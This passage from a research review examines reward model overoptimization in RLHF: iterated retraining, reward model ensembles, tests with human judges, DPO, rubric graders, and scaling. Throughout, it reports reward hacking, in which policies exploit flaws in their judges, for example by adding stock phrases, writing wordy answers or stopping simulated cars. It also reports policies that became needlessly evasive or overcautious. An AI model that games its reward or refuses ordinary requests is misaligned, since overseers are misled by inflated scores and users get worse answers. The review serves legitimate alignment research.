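Developers can also collect new comparisons of the optimized policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on them and optimize again. The new reward model is then trained on text that was unlike the old one's training data. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to estimate the benefit.

Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each starting from the policy that the last one produced and using a new reward model. If every round follows the law with the same α and β, one round gains

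(d/k) (α − β log(d/k))

Multiplying by k and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k gives the total:

R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

The gain is β d log k larger than the gain from a single round over the same distance. The α term is unchanged, so fresh labels do not remove the errors it reflects. Gao and colleagues identify these errors with regressional Goodhart.

The formula has a striking consequence for the peak. It is the original law with α + β log k in place of α. Putting this into the peak formula moves the peak from d = exp(α/β − 1) to

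d = k exp(α/β − 1)

The gold reward at the peak is β times the distance, so with k rounds it is also k times as high. Each round reaches the peak of a single run and adds that run's full gain before the next round begins. With the invented coefficients, one round peaks at 20 nats with a gold reward of 0.45. Four rounds would peak at about 320 nats with a reward of 1.8, and ten rounds at about 2,000 nats with 4.5.

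Such steady returns are hard to believe, and they follow from two assumptions that Gao and colleagues call simplifying. The first is that α and β stay the same, which makes the tenth round as productive as the first, though a policy that already writes good answers probably has fewer easy improvements left. The second is that the distances add up, so each round moves the policy the full amount further from the initial one. But a new reward model should penalize some habits the policy learned from the old one, and unlearning them would move the policy partway back toward where it started.

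Under the formula, gold reward also grows without limit as a run of fixed total distance is divided into more rounds. This results from the law's known flaw at very small distances, where its slope is infinite, because each round repeats the steep initial gain. Gao and colleagues note that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds and that the law must break down below some minimum distance, but they did not know either limit.

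### Retraining in the 2020 project

The summarization project went through several such rounds to produce its final reward models. The last step, from rm3 to rm4, is the best documented. OpenAI trained policies against rm3 (the early reward model in the overoptimization test) and against its 6.7-billion-parameter counterpart. Labelers judged the results, and OpenAI then trained rm4 on the old and new comparisons together.

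According to the label counts in the paper's appendix, the new data raised the number of comparisons from 47,145 to 64,709. Of the 17,564 new ones, 15,074 (86%) included at least one summary optimized against rm3 or its larger counterpart. In almost half, both summaries came from the same PPO policy, at either 9.4 or 19.0 nats, whereas rm3's own PPO data had stopped at 1.8 nats. No comparisons came from policies as extreme as the one at 250 nats.

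OpenAI then trained its final 1.3-billion-parameter policy against rm4, starting again from the supervised baseline. The policy wrote good summaries at 18 nats, which fits the idea that fresh labels extend a reward model's reliable range. But rm4's better training settings and cleaner data could also explain the result. Stiennon and colleagues write that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from. They did not repeat the overoptimization test with rm4, so nobody knows where its peak lay.

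### A direct test of repeated rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment on iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that the 2022 study had called for. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they collected the gold model's preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, which let the policies' KL divergence exceed 200 nats. They repeated almost every variant with eight random seeds.

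After one round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and turned negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences when each round had restarted from the initial policy, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. For most variants, the gains diminished after three rounds, and all variants still showed a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth.

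The variants differed in what they carried over from one round to the next. Of the options for training data, pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, however, a pooled reward model had trained on four times as much data as one trained on the latest round alone, so its advantage could come from the amount of data. The reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 preferences had no more data than the first-round model, yet they also prevented the collapse. Recent labels therefore help even without an increase in data, and keeping the old ones helps further.

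The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting each round from the initial policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last optimized policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its outputs had also become less varied, which left PPO with few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the old and new parameters gave steady improvement, but the most severely overoptimized runs still did not recover.

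These results contradict the k-fold peak. The 2022 formula describes continuing from the last policy, and that procedure did worst. The comparison is a somewhat imperfect test, because the formula's ideal schedule ends each round at the peak, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and passed overoptimized policies on to the next round. They consider early stopping important when training does not restart. Restarting avoids this problem, but its returns diminished too. With a restart, the distances do not add up across rounds, so another round helps only by improving the reward model.

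The test used small models and a simulated judge with fixed preferences. With human judges, each round would also take labeling time, and Wolf and colleagues say that pooling increases the computation needed to train the reward model each round.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. If one reward model overrates a bad answer by accident, the others may not, and their disagreement is a warning. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data. They differed only in the order of the data and in the random starting values of the output layer. The researchers tried three ways of turning five scores into one reward:

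- the average of the scores
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization
- the average minus a multiple of the variance, so that disagreement lowers the reward

An invented example shows the difference. Four of the five reward models score answer A close to 2, but the fifth has a flaw and scores it 5. All five score answer B close to 2.3.

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
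|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2, 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Answer B | 2.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The average still prefers answer A, so a policy can earn reward by exploiting a single faulty member. The other two rules prefer B.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. For best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved on the average final gold reward of the five reward models used singly by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Neither conservative rule showed any decline up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, but the plain average did decline with noisy labels.

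PPO optimizes more strongly, and the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization there without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of the 0.2 that a single reward model had needed, prevented the decline with no notable loss of gold reward. Ensembles of four or five reward models were enough, and the benefit persisted when the researchers used larger proxies or more data. Ensembles also avoid the extra pretraining that a larger reward model needs, because their members share one pretrained model and repeat only the last stage of training.

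Measurements of disagreement during PPO support the explanation. When the policy optimized the average score with clean labels, the variance among the five reward models almost tripled, which suggests that the policy was moving towards answers that some of the models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times under the average but only about 20% when the reward penalized variance.

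An ensemble's main weakness is that its members can share errors. The worst-case rule protects against overrating only if at least one member does not overrate the answer. If all five overrate it, the lowest score is also too high, and their agreement makes the variance small. Members trained from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. For example, four more copies of the smaller 2020 reward model, trained on the same data, would probably have learned the same preference for needless requests for advice.

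The randomly flipped labels may overstate the benefit of ensembles, because random mistakes have no common direction and different training runs can absorb them differently. People also make systematic mistakes, such as favoring longer summaries, which push every reward model in the ensemble the same way. *Helping or herding? Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, states a more cautious conclusion in its title. Reward hacking is a broader term for exploiting flaws in a reward.

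In 2025, Wolf and colleagues tested a more varied ensemble, whose members came from successive rounds and had each learned from the outputs of a different policy. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the members' scores was not significantly better than using the newest reward model alone, and averaging their parameters into a single model did about as well. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the most of all the variants. By the fourth round, both the average and the worst-case rule came close to the best method, which was to train one reward model on all the comparisons. That method runs only one reward model during PPO, while an ensemble runs every member on every output.

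## Do the curves hold outside the synthetic test?

In the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the summaries, but they tested only a few policies and fitted no formula. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to whole curves in 2022, using a reward model instead of people for all the judgments. Those formulas describe human opinion only as far as the reward model is a good substitute for people.

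### What the simulated judge leaves out

The gold model probably shares some errors with the proxies, and Gao and colleagues warn that this could keep their results from transferring to real settings. The gold model's labels are also perfectly consistent, so a proxy trained on people's inconsistent labels should be less accurate.

The design also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want, which Gao and colleagues consider its main limitation. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model that perfectly predicted the labelers' choices would also have given this trick a high score, so the trick would have counted as a success in a synthetic version of the experiment.

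All these omissions probably make the synthetic curves too optimistic. Quality should peak earlier or fall faster when people are the judges. The omissions are therefore more reason to doubt the fitted coefficients than to doubt that quality declines.

A test that uses different models is still synthetic if a model does the judging. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues mention "visually similar results" with WebGPT. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports overoptimization under PPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the gold model and the much smaller TinyLlama as the proxy. The gold score began to fall earlier when the proxy was trained on less data, as the 2022 results would suggest.

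### Two reward models from one set of human labels

Researchers at Anthropic ran a test that relied more directly on human judgments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split crowdworkers' comparisons of chatbot replies in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized policies against the first model and used the second only to check the results.

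The two models' scores were close at first. After about 150,000 training samples, they began to diverge, with the first model scoring the policy higher than the second. The researchers repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the scores diverged every time. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

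The second reward model can expose errors that come from the particular comparisons used to train the first, but not a bias present in both halves of the data, such as one toward long replies. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. A gap between the two scores also shows only that the policy gained less than the first score indicated, not that quality fell.

The 2022 study took its distance scale, d, from these runs, in which reward rose roughly in proportion to d for much of training. Bai and colleagues explain that this should happen while the policy has changed only a little, because the initial policy has not been optimized for reward and so is unlikely to sit at a peak. Both d and the reward should then grow in proportion to a small change. Policies of different sizes followed roughly parallel lines when the same reward model trained and scored them.

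Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward at a given divergence. The inequality for normally distributed rewards, described earlier, has the same shape. The line and the bound both concern the score that training optimizes, so they support using d as a scale but don't show when human ratings begin to fall.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold conversations with policies saved at different points in training. They converted the workers' choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate. A one-point difference in reward corresponds to 174 Elo points, or a win rate of 73%. The policies improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

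Part of this shortfall arose because the policy was trained to write a single reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, but in the test it took part in the whole conversation. When the researchers had the reward model score the crowdworkers' actual conversations, a significant part of the shortfall disappeared. A developer who sees human ratings fall short of the proxy reward should therefore check whether the prompts have changed before blaming the reward model.

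Bai and colleagues describe slower improvement than expected, but no decline. In a separate test of best-of-n, human ratings were still rising at n = 64. Best-of-64 is only 3.2 nats from the initial policy, which is too little optimization to rule out a later peak.

They did see overoptimization in one part of the task. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. The policy's average score had reached the upper end of the scores in the comparison data on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but was still well within the usual range on requests for help. A policy can evidently be past its peak on one kind of prompt and short of it on another, and a single curve averaged over all prompts would not show this.

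Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also found human evidence that fresh labels help. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. The first used only comparisons from early models, while the second drew equally on early models, best-of-n sampling and policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

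### People as both labelers and judges

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the fullest test with people in *AlpacaFarm*. They trained a reward model on crowdworkers' comparisons of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's answers to 10,000 instructions. They then optimized the LLaMA model's answers against this reward model with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n outputs. Crowdworkers compared the resulting answers to 805 instructions with answers from Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

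The policies' win rates rose with proxy reward up to a point and then fell, which reproduces the 2020 result on a much broader task and with a different group of people. However, Dubois and colleagues plotted win rate against proxy reward, not KL divergence, so their curves cannot be used to test formulas written in d.

They also repeated the experiment with language models as both labelers and judges. One version used a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65% versus 66%). The other used a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from several models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random. The researchers measured each source's consistency by how often one judgment differed from the majority of three others.

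| Source of the training labels | Share of judgments that differ from the majority | Did win rates eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 43% | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |

Dubois and colleagues conclude that inconsistent labels partly explain the strong overoptimization seen with human labelers, because such labels make the reward model worse. In further tests, overoptimization was strongest when the varied pool was combined with the flipped labels, and it also seemed to appear with the flipped labels alone.

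Policies trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt may have shown no decline because optimization stopped before their peak. The *AlpacaFarm* runs went up to best-of-1,024, which is 5.9 nats, and 390 steps of PPO with a KL penalty. The 2022 study covered a different range, and its gold reward fell even though the labels had no noise. Noise is therefore not necessary for a decline, but it seems to make it start earlier, so coefficients fitted to noiseless labels will probably place the peak too late for human labels.

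*AlpacaFarm* also shows that a gain measured by simulated judges can disappear when people judge. The simulated annotators gave PPO trained on their own noisy labels a win rate of 47%, compared with 37% for its starting model. With human judges, the best such PPO policy won 43% of the time and the starting model 44%. PPO trained on human labels reached 55% with human judges, so PPO could produce a real improvement.

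Simulated judges were more reliable for ranking training methods, which they put in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A simulated judge may therefore be good enough to show which of two methods works better and still be wrong about how much a particular policy has improved.

The human evidence also has limits. Dubois and colleagues selected 16 crowdworkers by how well they agreed with the researchers, although the paper's discussion of limitations gives the number as 13. These workers tended to prefer longer answers. All the instructions were fairly simple requests with no follow-up, and every policy came from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

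### When the labels ask for the wrong thing

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers' ratings of its harmlessness declined late in training, and even a perfect reward model would not have prevented this.

The crowdworkers who judged the policy had different instructions from the workers who supplied its training labels. The earlier instructions did not discourage evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and the labels probably rewarded them. For the new test, Anthropic told workers to choose a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The researchers suspect that training against the reward model kept making the policy more evasive, and that the new judges marked it down for this.

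This decline would look like ordinary overoptimization if plotted against training time, but the fault lies in the labels, not in the model trained on them. A gold model trained on the old labels would have kept rewarding the evasive replies, so the decline could not have appeared in the 2022 setup. A larger proxy or more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped.

### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

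Some training methods never optimize against a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = KL coefficient × log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Let z be the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, multiplied by the KL coefficient. DPO trains the policy directly by reducing −log σ(z), the usual reward-model loss, so the policy's own probabilities in effect serve as a reward model.

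Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such methods also overoptimize. They compared DPO with two relatives, IPO and SLiC, whose losses are (z − 1)² and max(0, 1 − z) respectively. They used the 2020 study's Reddit summarization task, with 92,000 preference pairs from OpenAI's data, and trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven KL coefficients each. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

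This setup avoids some weaknesses of the 2022 design. The training labels came from people and so contain human inconsistency. The judge comes from a different model family than the policies and did not produce the labels, which makes shared errors less likely. The judge is still a model, though, and may share some of the labelers' preferences.

With all three methods, win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many policies began to decline before completing one pass through the training data, and those with a weak KL constraint did best after about a quarter of it. The 1-billion-parameter policies overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter ones were more resistant. IPO was the most robust method and showed little or no decline at the largest size. DPO and SLiC also gave similar curves with a different model, Gemma2-2b, and Anthropic's data on helpfulness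 and harmlessness.

### What the fit to GPT-4's win rates supports

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning law, R = d (α − β log d), using GPT-4's win rate in place of gold reward. The law's root-mean-square error, which measures the typical distance between the points and the curve, was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. They found this somewhat surprising because the law came from a different training method.

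But a quadratic in d did about as well. The 2022 law for best-of-n, R = d (α − βd), is a quadratic in d, so these data cannot show which of the two laws describes direct training better. They do support using d as the distance scale, because both successful formulas use d, while the one that failed uses its square.

Small differences between formulas are also hard to detect with this data. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and each combination of method and model size has only seven final policies, plus four intermediate checkpoints from each run. Win rates must also stay between 0% and 100%, whereas the reward in the 2022 law falls without limit, so the law can match win rates only over part of the range. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula to results they already had, which is a weaker test than the advance prediction for best-of-n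 in 2022.

Direct training makes the decline harder to predict in one respect. Researchers can test the policy's implicit reward like any reward model, by checking how often it ranks a preferred summary above a rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the policy's win rate, and the training loss had little or none either. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. In 2022, by contrast, Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that a reward model with a lower loss is more robust.

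Summary length explains some of the failure. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted the implicit reward of a policy's summaries much better for the 1-billion-parameter policies than for the larger ones, and better under a tight KL budget than a loose one. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies more on simple features. But a penalty on length did not eliminate the hump for the 2.8-billion-parameter policies and may have made it worse, so length was only one of the features that these policies exploited.

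### How a policy can drift without a reward model

With PPO, the policy writes new text, which the reward model may overrate. DPO trains only on a fixed set of answers, so its decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO's loss compares the two answers in each pair and does not determine how much probability the policy gives to everything else.

Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible answers. The data contain two judgments, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. If the initial policy gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy could give each a probability of one half, or it could give both almost no probability and nearly always produce the third answer, which no labeler has seen.

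To test whether training does this, the researchers built a small artificial task in which they could track the probability of every possible sequence. They trained a policy on a single preference between two sequences, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The peak therefore appears to be a general risk of learning from limited comparisons, with or without a separate reward model.

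### Rubrics and prompted judges

Many developers now use a prompted language model to score answers during training. *Constitutional AI* describes an early sign that this practice can go wrong. For some policies, Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that followed written principles. After too much training, these policies became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

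More recent systems often use a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tested this method with medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

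Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each category. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Subject | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
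|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. That policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. Larger policies had the same problem. The share of rejected credits in medicine also rose by about 25 points for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

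The graders made fairly ordinary mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or merely discussed the right topic. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, in almost the same mix. Training mainly increased the number of each kind.

A stronger grader also did not fix the rubrics. Judges who used the rubric preferred the policy trained with the stronger grader to the original model, while strong judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually accurate, less concise and less relevant. The disagreement resembles the change of instructions at Anthropic, because even an accurate grader can reward the wrong thing if the criteria leave out what matters.

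Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the difference followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best value came within 100 training steps of the panel's. The training reward did not reveal the turning point, because it kept rising to the end or nearly so.

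*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an even clearer peak when the test questions differ from the training questions. The gold score of a policy trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a difficult version of HealthBench at about step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had climbed to 72%, but the gold score had fallen and the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 points. The gold score of a policy trained on science questions dropped 22 points from its peak. The paper identifies this as the pattern Gao and colleagues established for learned reward models.

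A lower proxy score can accompany better answers. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a variant that gives the grader's score less influence when a separate check suggests it is unreliable. The proxy, GPT-4o-mini, gave the variant a lower score than ordinary GRPO (0.549 against 0.564), but an independent judge gave it a higher one (0.317 against 0.271). Because these results come from one checkpoint, they show a gap between the proxy and the judge but can't show whether the judge's score peaked and then fell during training.

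*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple model of such failures, in which a judge's score is the sum of the true reward, random noise and a bias towards features such as wordiness or flattery. A policy can keep raising its score by increasing those features while the true reward stays the same or falls.

The rubric studies add evidence of a peak under current training methods, but their gold scores also come from language models. Their curves are plotted against training steps rather than KL divergence, so they do not test the 2022 formulas.

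### How far each claim carries over

The existence of a peak is well supported. Researchers have found it with human judges on two tasks, with several training methods, and with both learned reward models and prompted graders. But in some runs, consistent labels, a strong grader or the IPO loss prevented a visible decline, at least within the range the researchers tested.

The evidence for the functional form is narrower. The reinforcement-learning law fits gold rewards in the 2022 setup and win rates judged by GPT-4 for direct training on Reddit summaries, but a simple quadratic in d fits the win rates equally well. The best-of-n law's advance prediction has been confirmed only with the gold model as judge. For now, the evidence for d as a measure of distance is stronger than the evidence that either formula describes human judgment.

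None of these studies fitted α and β to human ratings. The 2022 values come from particular reward models trained on noiseless labels, and the *AlpacaFarm* results suggest that human inconsistency would change them. Nobody can therefore use these values to calculate a safe KL budget for a system that people will judge.

Cost no longer seems a good reason for this gap. Measuring a win rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 comparisons, so testing ten policies for each of five reward models would take about 53,000. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for 805 comparisons, or about 30 cents each. At that price, all 53,000 would cost roughly $16,000, although labelers as closely supervised as OpenAI's would cost more.

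## What do the two studies predict for stronger policies?

The largest policy in either study had 6.7 billion parameters, and developers now train far more capable ones. "Stronger" can mean four things. A policy can have more parameters, or developers can optimize it harder against the same reward model. It may also be capable enough to look for flaws in its judge on purpose, or do work that its judges cannot check. The two studies cover these cases very unevenly.

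| What "stronger" means | 2020 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | No prediction, since the overoptimization test used one policy size | Smaller gain, peak at the same KL divergence, same proxy-gold gap |
| More optimization | Human ratings rise, then fall | Gold reward rises, then falls, along a fitted curve |
| Searching for flaws on purpose | No prediction | No prediction, and a warning that the laws may break down |
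| Work that judges cannot check | No prediction | No prediction, since the gold judge is right by definition |

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, most visibly with best-of-n. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the proxy-gold gap was also almost the same, although the researchers had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy's errors sooner. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The larger policy did not learn faster, and after the same number of PPO steps it had moved less from its starting point.

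The possible explanation in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats reinforcement learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the initial policy is the prior belief and the reward model supplies the evidence that updates it. On this view, a larger initial policy is a better model of the human demonstrations, but it is optimized against the same reward model, with the same errors.

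In both laws, if the peak is lower but at the same distance, α and β have shrunk by the same factor.

The proxy can be less reliable for the larger policy even when the gap between proxy and gold reward is the same for both. Suppose the smaller policy's proxy reward rises by 1.0 and its gold reward by 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.4. If the larger policy's gold reward rises by only 0.3 with the same gap, its proxy reward rises by 0.7. The gold gain is then 43% of the proxy gain, compared with 60% for the smaller policy.

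Gao and colleagues call this part of their work brief and warn that they could have missed a trend by testing only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart. The 2020 study doesn't settle the question, because its two main policies differed in size but each had its own reward model of matching size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller policies overoptimize sooner in direct training, but this finding has the same problem, because in direct training the policy also serves as its own reward model.

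### Four policy sizes with language-model judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested more model sizes on short-story writing, a task with no checkable answer. They first trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. On new pairs, the gold judge picked the higher-voted story 79% of the time. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs and trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

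They trained two kinds of judge at every size. An answer-only judge immediately names the better story and is trained on labeled examples. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first and is trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned through an online version of DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a small judge chose between them, and the policy learned from the choice. Training lasted about 460 steps, and the researchers collected stories every 10 steps. The gold judge compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings.

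The small judge stayed at 4 billion parameters while the policy size varied. The last column of the table shows how much higher the best rating was under the answer-only judge than under the reasoning judge.

| Policy parameters | Step of the highest gold rating, reasoning judge | Lead of the answer-only judge in Elo points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end | −35 (−134 to 49) |
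| 1.7 billion | Near the end | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4 billion | About 320 | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 8 billion | About 130 | 302 (158 to 573) |

With the answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings, and the 8-billion-parameter policy was still close to its best at step 450. With the reasoning judge, the largest policy also peaked highest but began to decline much sooner than the others. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses earlier, but say their data do not identify the mechanism.

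An earlier peak in training steps does not contradict the 2022 result, which concerns KL divergence, because a larger policy could reach the same divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues plot gold ratings against saved KL values, but they could not fully reconstruct how earlier software had processed those values. Some are negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. The researchers therefore do not derive a KL budget from these values, and it remains unknown whether the larger policies peaked at a smaller divergence.

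The clearest case of overoptimization came from a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size. Its gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. By the Elo formula, a story from the peak would win about 85% of the gold judge's comparisons with one from the end. Over the same steps, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. A policy that used an untrained reasoning judge peaked lower but finished higher, at 542. However, the ratings were noisy, and ten steps earlier the first policy had still led by 577 to 414.

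More accurate judges often trained worse policies. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge's labels more often than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked higher. The average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%, and the interval for the lead excluded zero in five of them. A reasoning judge taken from partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. At least for judges of different kinds, this weakens the 2022 paper's suggestion that a reward model with a lower loss on held-out comparisons is also more robust.

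Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's peak Elo from 1,488 to 1,719. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. In a formula fitted to all 16 combinations, each doubling of policy size is associated with 176 more Elo points under answer-only judges and 119 under reasoning judges. Each doubling of judge size is associated with 136 and 116 more points, respectively. The formula has six coefficients and was fitted after the fact, so it summarizes these 16 results and does not forecast how larger models would perform.

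All of these ratings depend on one gold judge, an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share preferences with the smaller answer-only judges. When a different Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compared the best stories from both kinds of training, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. The high gold ratings also coincided with monotonous writing. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect a habit that runs through all of them, so the gold judge may have missed some overoptimization. The researchers also ran each combination only once, in a single domain, and did not have people judge the stories.

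### Agents that found a loophole only when larger

Stronger evidence against size-independence comes from outside language modeling. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four simulated tasks: directing self-driving cars, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing a video game. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas for these tasks, each paired with a true reward. They trained agents on the flawed formulas, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

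For five of the nine formulas, larger agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain size because the agent switched to a different kind of behavior. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition.

In one of the traffic tasks, for example, the agent controls cars that have to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The true goal is to keep commutes short, but the flawed formula rewards high average speed. Small agents merge and slow the highway traffic a little, while larger agents stop their cars on the ramp. Average speed rises because the highway cars greatly outnumber the stopped ones, but the passengers on the ramp never arrive, so the average commute becomes much longer.

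In the epidemic task, the larger agent imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of strain. It kept both illness and average restrictions low, but its reward formula left out the political harm of imposing strict rules without a visible emergency. Whether this policy is worse depends on how much weight the researchers chose to give that harm. Larger size also did not always lower the true score. In the video game, where the agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, a larger agent flew more skillfully and earned a higher true score.

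In most cases, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, both early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was negative only in the merging task that rewarded speed. A developer who compared the two rewards on early behavior would therefore have had little warning that the proxies were flawed.

Several differences could explain why Pan and colleagues found an effect of size and Gao and colleagues did not:

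- The agents in the simulations learned their tasks from nothing, so size could determine which strategies they were able to discover. Both policies in the 2022 study had already learned from a large body of text and could write almost any kind of answer.
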